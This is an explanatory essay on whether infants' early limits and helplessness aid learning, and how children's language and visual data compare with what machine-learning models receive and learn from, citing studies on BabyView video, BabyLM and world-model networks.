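Infants' early limits probably explain only part of how they learn from so little data. Some limits may make learning easier, but much of infants' helplessness seems to result from growing a very large brain. Children learn language from far less data than machines do, but the gap is harder to measure for vision. One network with an unusual learning objective did well on several visual tasks after training only on children's recordings, which did not adapt to the network as it learned.

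### Could early limits be useful?

Turkewitz and Kenny (1982) proposed in *Limitations on input as a basis for neural organization and perceptual development* that infants' weak senses help to organise later development. The conventional view had treated them as handicaps to overcome. The senses begin working at different times, so one that matures early can become organised before the others compete with it. The early-blur experiments with neural networks tested a related idea.

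If this theory is right, removing a limit too soon should do harm. Rats' eyes normally open about two weeks after birth. In *The Effects of Early Eyelid Opening on the Development of Intersensory Relationships*, Kenny (1984) tested the theory by opening rat pups' eyelids early.

Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, suggests a broader benefit. Because adults feed and protect children, children can explore more, trying options that may turn out worse than familiar ones but provide information. An adult does the same when trying a new restaurant instead of returning to a favourite.

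Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method that starts with large random changes and gradually settles down. If a change makes the current solution worse by Δ, the standard rule accepts it with probability

exp(−Δ/T),

where T, the "temperature", falls during the search. When Δ is 1, the method accepts the change 61% of the time at T = 2 but only 0.7% of the time at T = 0.2. Early in the search, it can therefore abandon a fairly good solution and find a much better one far away. Chickens follow the opposite strategy, in Gopnik's view. They hatch with narrow but well-developed abilities and mature quickly.

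Children explore more than adults, but *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* (2023) notes that it is unclear why exploration declines with age. Children know less and have longer to use what they discover, so exploring would make sense for them even if childhood had not evolved to encourage exploration.

### Is helplessness a by-product of a large brain?

The best-known explanation for why human babies are born helpless is the obstetrical dilemma. Walking upright limits the size of the birth canal, and human babies have large heads, so they must be born while their brains are still immature. Another explanation is that birth begins when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply.

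Supporters of the energy explanation put the limit on a mother's energy use at about 2.1 times her resting rate before pregnancy, based on data from 12 British women. In *Take it to the limit*, Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) combined 12 studies of 303 women. Average energy use exceeded the limit in a third of the studies, and overall it kept rising towards birth instead of levelling off. They calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kg at 40 weeks to push its mother past the limit.

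Humans may not be born especially early. Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) compared 140 mammal species in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*. A newborn human's brain is slightly less than 25% of its adult size, compared with 35% to 40% for a chimpanzee's. But this percentage also depends on the size of the adult brain. If adult brains doubled in size while newborn brains stayed the same, the percentage would halve.

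Humans seem to have evolved to be born with less developed brains than other great apes. Human pregnancies are slightly longer, and newborn brains slightly larger, than those of the last ancestor shared with chimpanzees, while adult brains have grown far more. Gómez-Robles and colleagues estimate that a pregnancy of 321 days would bring human babies to the same stage of brain development as other newborn great apes. Other researchers have often put the figure at 21 months.

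Only 13 of 215 events in brain development moved from before birth to after it during human evolution. Most mark the start of myelination, in which nerve fibres gain an insulating layer. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023) accepts that human pregnancy is not unusually short, but argues that the baby's need to fit through the birth canal influenced how long pregnancy lasts.

### Is infancy a form of pretraining?

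If newborns' brains are fairly mature, immaturity alone may not explain why infants can do so little. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) propose that infants spend their helpless period on something like the pretraining of a foundation model, a large network that learns from broad data and can then adapt quickly to many tasks.

Cusack and colleagues draw partly on brain scans. Newborns already have brain connections and networks of activity much like those of adults, and in the first months sights, sounds and touch activate many brain areas. But young infants know few words, so they can't learn much from labels, and they can perform few actions, which limits what they can learn from rewards. The researchers conclude that infants mainly learn patterns in what they sense before connecting those patterns to categories or actions.

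Cusack and colleagues also point to simulated agents that learn to walk or run. An agent trained directly on one of these tasks may need complete retraining for another, while one that first learns by watching can adapt to many. This shows that an inactive first stage can help a machine, but not that human inactivity evolved for this reason. They acknowledge another difficulty, that macaques have similar visual representations despite a shorter helpless period.

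Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, reject the idea of a first stage in which learning is disconnected from action. They give four reasons:

1. **Infants act from the start.** Fetuses learn how their movements affect what they feel, and infants between two and five months old begin making sounds to get adults to respond.
2. **Different kinds of learning interact.** By three months, an infant's own experience of acting changes what the infant expects other people to do. Language influences how infants form categories from three to four months.
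3. **Infants develop at different rates.** If a long inactive period improved learning, early walkers should pay a price, but they tend to develop language earlier.
4. **Newborns are not so helpless.** They can find a nipple and attract adults' attention, although they cannot walk or talk.

The first two points are strong evidence against a complete separation between learning and action. But they are consistent with a weaker version of Cusack and colleagues' proposal, in which infants learn mostly by observation at first. The evidence from early walkers is less decisive, because some children may develop faster in every way. Caregiving practices can shift the age of walking by months, so comparing children whose caregivers use different practices would be a better test, if the practices did not also affect language.

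Zettersten and colleagues suggest that a long childhood evolved to allow social learning. Cusack and colleagues expect infants to learn about the non-social world at least as quickly. Measuring how infants' brain activity changes in response to people and to objects could help decide between these two views.

### What would distinguish an adaptation from a by-product?

Jinsi and colleagues found that brief early blur helped their network learn categories, and they suggest that infants' poor vision may partly be an adaptation, a trait that evolved because it was useful. But a by-product can also turn out to be useful, so the benefit in their simulation does not show why infants' vision is blurred.

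Stronger evidence would be a limit that lasts longer than brain growth requires. If humans had evolved a longer period of helplessness to give them extra time to learn, they should walk later than their brain size predicts. But Gómez-Robles and colleagues cite research showing that brain size accurately predicts when humans and other mammals begin to walk.

*Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that bird species whose young hatch helpless have larger adult brains for their body size than species whose young hatch well developed. This fits the idea that helplessness supports learning, but the food that parents bring to helpless chicks might instead make the larger brains possible.

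The most direct test is to change a limit and measure what happens to later learning, as Kenny did with rats. Even a clear benefit could explain why the trait evolved only if it outweighed the risks of helplessness.

Helplessness could also have begun as a by-product of large brains and then influenced evolution. Jinsi and colleagues describe a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd in which large brains require babies to be born early and helpless, and helpless babies need intelligent parents, which favours still larger brains. In this account, helplessness contributes to the evolution of human intelligence even if it does not help infants learn.

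### How many words does a child hear?

Large language models receive about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children, according to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023). Frank's table of assumptions for a chart of the gap, posted in *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"*, compares a model trained on 10 trillion words with a child who hears between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. The higher estimate for children also includes 250,000 words of reading a week after the age of five.

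| Age | Low estimate | High estimate | How many times more the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million words | 60 million words | 170,000 to 1.7 million |
| 20 | 24 million words | 435 million words | 23,000 to 420,000 |

The ratio of a model's training text to the language a child hears depends heavily on the child's age and the estimate used, but the model always receives thousands of times more. This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns many languages and far more facts than any child, and much of its text goes toward teaching it these. A fairer comparison is how much language each needs to reach the same level of ability.

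Recent improvements in method have narrowed that gap for common grammar. After training on 100 million words, the best BabyLM models came close to individual people on the main grammar test, though they still do badly on rarer structures.

Making a model cheaper to train is different from making it learn from less data. Developers can also cut the cost of using a model by training a smaller one on more text, which widens the gap between the amount of data models and infants learn from.

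### How much does a child see?

Children may receive more visual data than many machines. A child who is awake for ten hours a day has about 7,300 hours of visual experience by age two. Aw and colleagues' largest video collection contains about 7,000 hours, and BabyView's 868 hours equal less than three months of that child's waking time.

Counting images instead of hours gives a different answer. Cusack and colleagues assume that an infant sees a new object every ten seconds. At that rate, an infant sees 3,600 objects a day, or 1.3 million a year, close to the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet. But a child may see the same cup hundreds of times, whereas ImageNet's photographs mostly show different things.

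Measuring the data of children and language models in bytes does not solve the problem, because no single unit captures how much a learner can gain from what it receives. Suppose a child's eyes supply one megabyte of information per second. By the age of three, the child has received about 39 terabytes, compared with about 6 terabytes for a trillion words of text at six bytes each. The child then appears to have more data than the language model, but most of what the eyes receive in one second repeats what they received the second before, and a person who sits in a dark room for an hour learns little from it.

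### Why do standard models struggle with children's video?

Long and colleagues tested whether more children's video would be enough by training networks on increasing amounts of it from SAYCam and BabyView. They used DINOv2, a self-supervised method that works well on photographs. They then kept each network's visual features fixed and trained a simple classifier on those features to sort ImageNet photographs.

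The full collection included about 16 million frames from BabyView alone, more than ten times the number of photographs in ImageNet. The network still classified only 53% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 78% for one trained on ImageNet. Doubling the BabyView video from 430 to 868 hours did not change the score. Adults' head-camera video gave a similar score, 54%, so the difficulty is not specific to children's recordings.

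Extrapolating the trend suggested that the network would need more than 10 million hours of video to match people. A person awake for ten hours a day would take over 2,700 years to see that much. This estimate is very rough because it goes thousands of times beyond the available data. The test also suits networks trained on ImageNet, and toddlers could not name many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Long and colleagues therefore call for tests that suit both children and machines.

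Language performance improved more with additional data. A small GPT-2 model chose the grammatical sentence 63% of the time after training on 1.7 million words from BabyView, and a model trained on 24.5 million words of other speech to children chose it 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Long and colleagues suspect that transcripts are easier to learn from because they already divide speech into words.

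### Learning words from what a child sees and hears

Connecting words to sights is harder. *EgoBabyVLM* measures how closely the speech in a recording matches the picture at that moment. A pretrained network gives each real pair of picture and words a similarity score, then does the same for randomly shuffled pairs. If P and Q are the distributions of the two sets of scores, then

alignment = JSD(P‖Q),

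where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The researchers trained two kinds of model on several collections of similar size. One learned to match pictures with words, and the other learned to write captions. The researchers then tested how well each model matched words or short sentences with the right pictures. Guessing would give 50%.

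| Training data | Alignment | Matching model | Caption model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Training on BabyView barely helped either kind of model on this test. CVCL had learned some words from a single child's recordings, but its main test used pictures from the same child's video.

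To test whether alignment was responsible, the researchers gave some of the photographs the wrong captions. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, and to 48.8% when all of them were. Alignment therefore matters, but with three-quarters of the captions wrong, the model still scored 61.2%, well above the model trained on BabyView. So weak alignment may not be the only problem with children's recordings, which also have less varied scenes and shorter, less descriptive sentences.

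### How far can a different objective go?

Aw and colleagues used the same children's video but changed the training objective. Their network fills in most of one video frame using another, and it learns to minimise the average squared error of its predictions. They call it a zero-shot world model because, once trained, it can perform a task without training on examples of that task.

The researchers extract information from the network by making a small change to its input and comparing the new prediction with the old one. For example, they can find the outline of a cup by moving one small patch of it. If the network predicts that the rest of the cup will move too while the table stays still, everything that moves together must belong to the cup.

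After training on BabyView, the network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away, using a pair of views like those from two eyes. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a test about simple physical events, such as a hand pushing one object into another. It outlined objects about as well as some networks trained on outlines that people drew, but not as well as the best such network.

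A version trained on 132 hours from one child, or about 13 days of waking life, did similarly well on most tasks. Neither version had an environment that adapted to what it had learned, so learning these skills does not seem to require one. The network may still have benefited from the children's choices, which the recordings preserve.

The objective made a large difference. Networks did much worse when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames instead of showing one in full. The method of getting answers also mattered, and the best results on every task required combining it with the objective that showed one frame in full.

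The researchers designed the procedures for finding objects and judging distance, so this success does not show that the right learning rule can replace inborn structure. Aw and colleagues call their approach "architectural nativism", the view that evolution supplies the learning method and a few simple procedures, while experience supplies the knowledge.

The network also learns only part of what infants learn. Because it compares just two frames, it cannot be tested on whether a hidden object still exists. It does not learn the names or categories of objects. The video contains direct evidence of movement and distance, but someone may say the word "cup" long before or after the cup appears. This difference could explain why a new objective worked so well for physical understanding while the models in *EgoBabyVLM* learned so few words.

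### Inborn structure, several senses and action

Evolution may also give infants a better starting point than most networks have. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues distinguish inborn knowledge from inborn biases, which affect what an infant notices and learns. Newborns prefer patterns with more detail at the top, and within months this develops into a preference for faces. Newborns also prefer speech to other sounds, although they may have learned this partly in the womb.

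A simple built-in bias can help a system learn a great deal. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues describe a computer model designed to notice when one moving thing makes another move. With this bias, it learned from video to recognise hands and the direction of people's gaze. Comparing infants' and models' data only by hours or words leaves out the long period of evolution that produced such biases.

Infants also learn from several senses at once. People born blind have more difficulty judging some distances by sound, which suggests that sight helps to train hearing. Current methods have not reproduced this kind of benefit using children's recordings. In *EgoBabyVLM*, training on BabyView's pictures and words together lowered one model's score on language-only tests from 72.4% to 71.4% and the other's from 58.8% to 54.6%. The models received only images and text, so the result does not rule out a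 benefit from touch, movement or the sound of a voice.

Action is harder to study with recordings. When an infant turns to look at a dog, the brain has information about both the intended movement and the new view, but the video captures only the view. Long and colleagues suggest using the camera's motion sensors to recover some of the information about movement. Aw and colleagues' results indicate that a learner can understand simple physical events without acting. Action may matter more for learning words, which toddlers do best while holding up the object a parent is naming.
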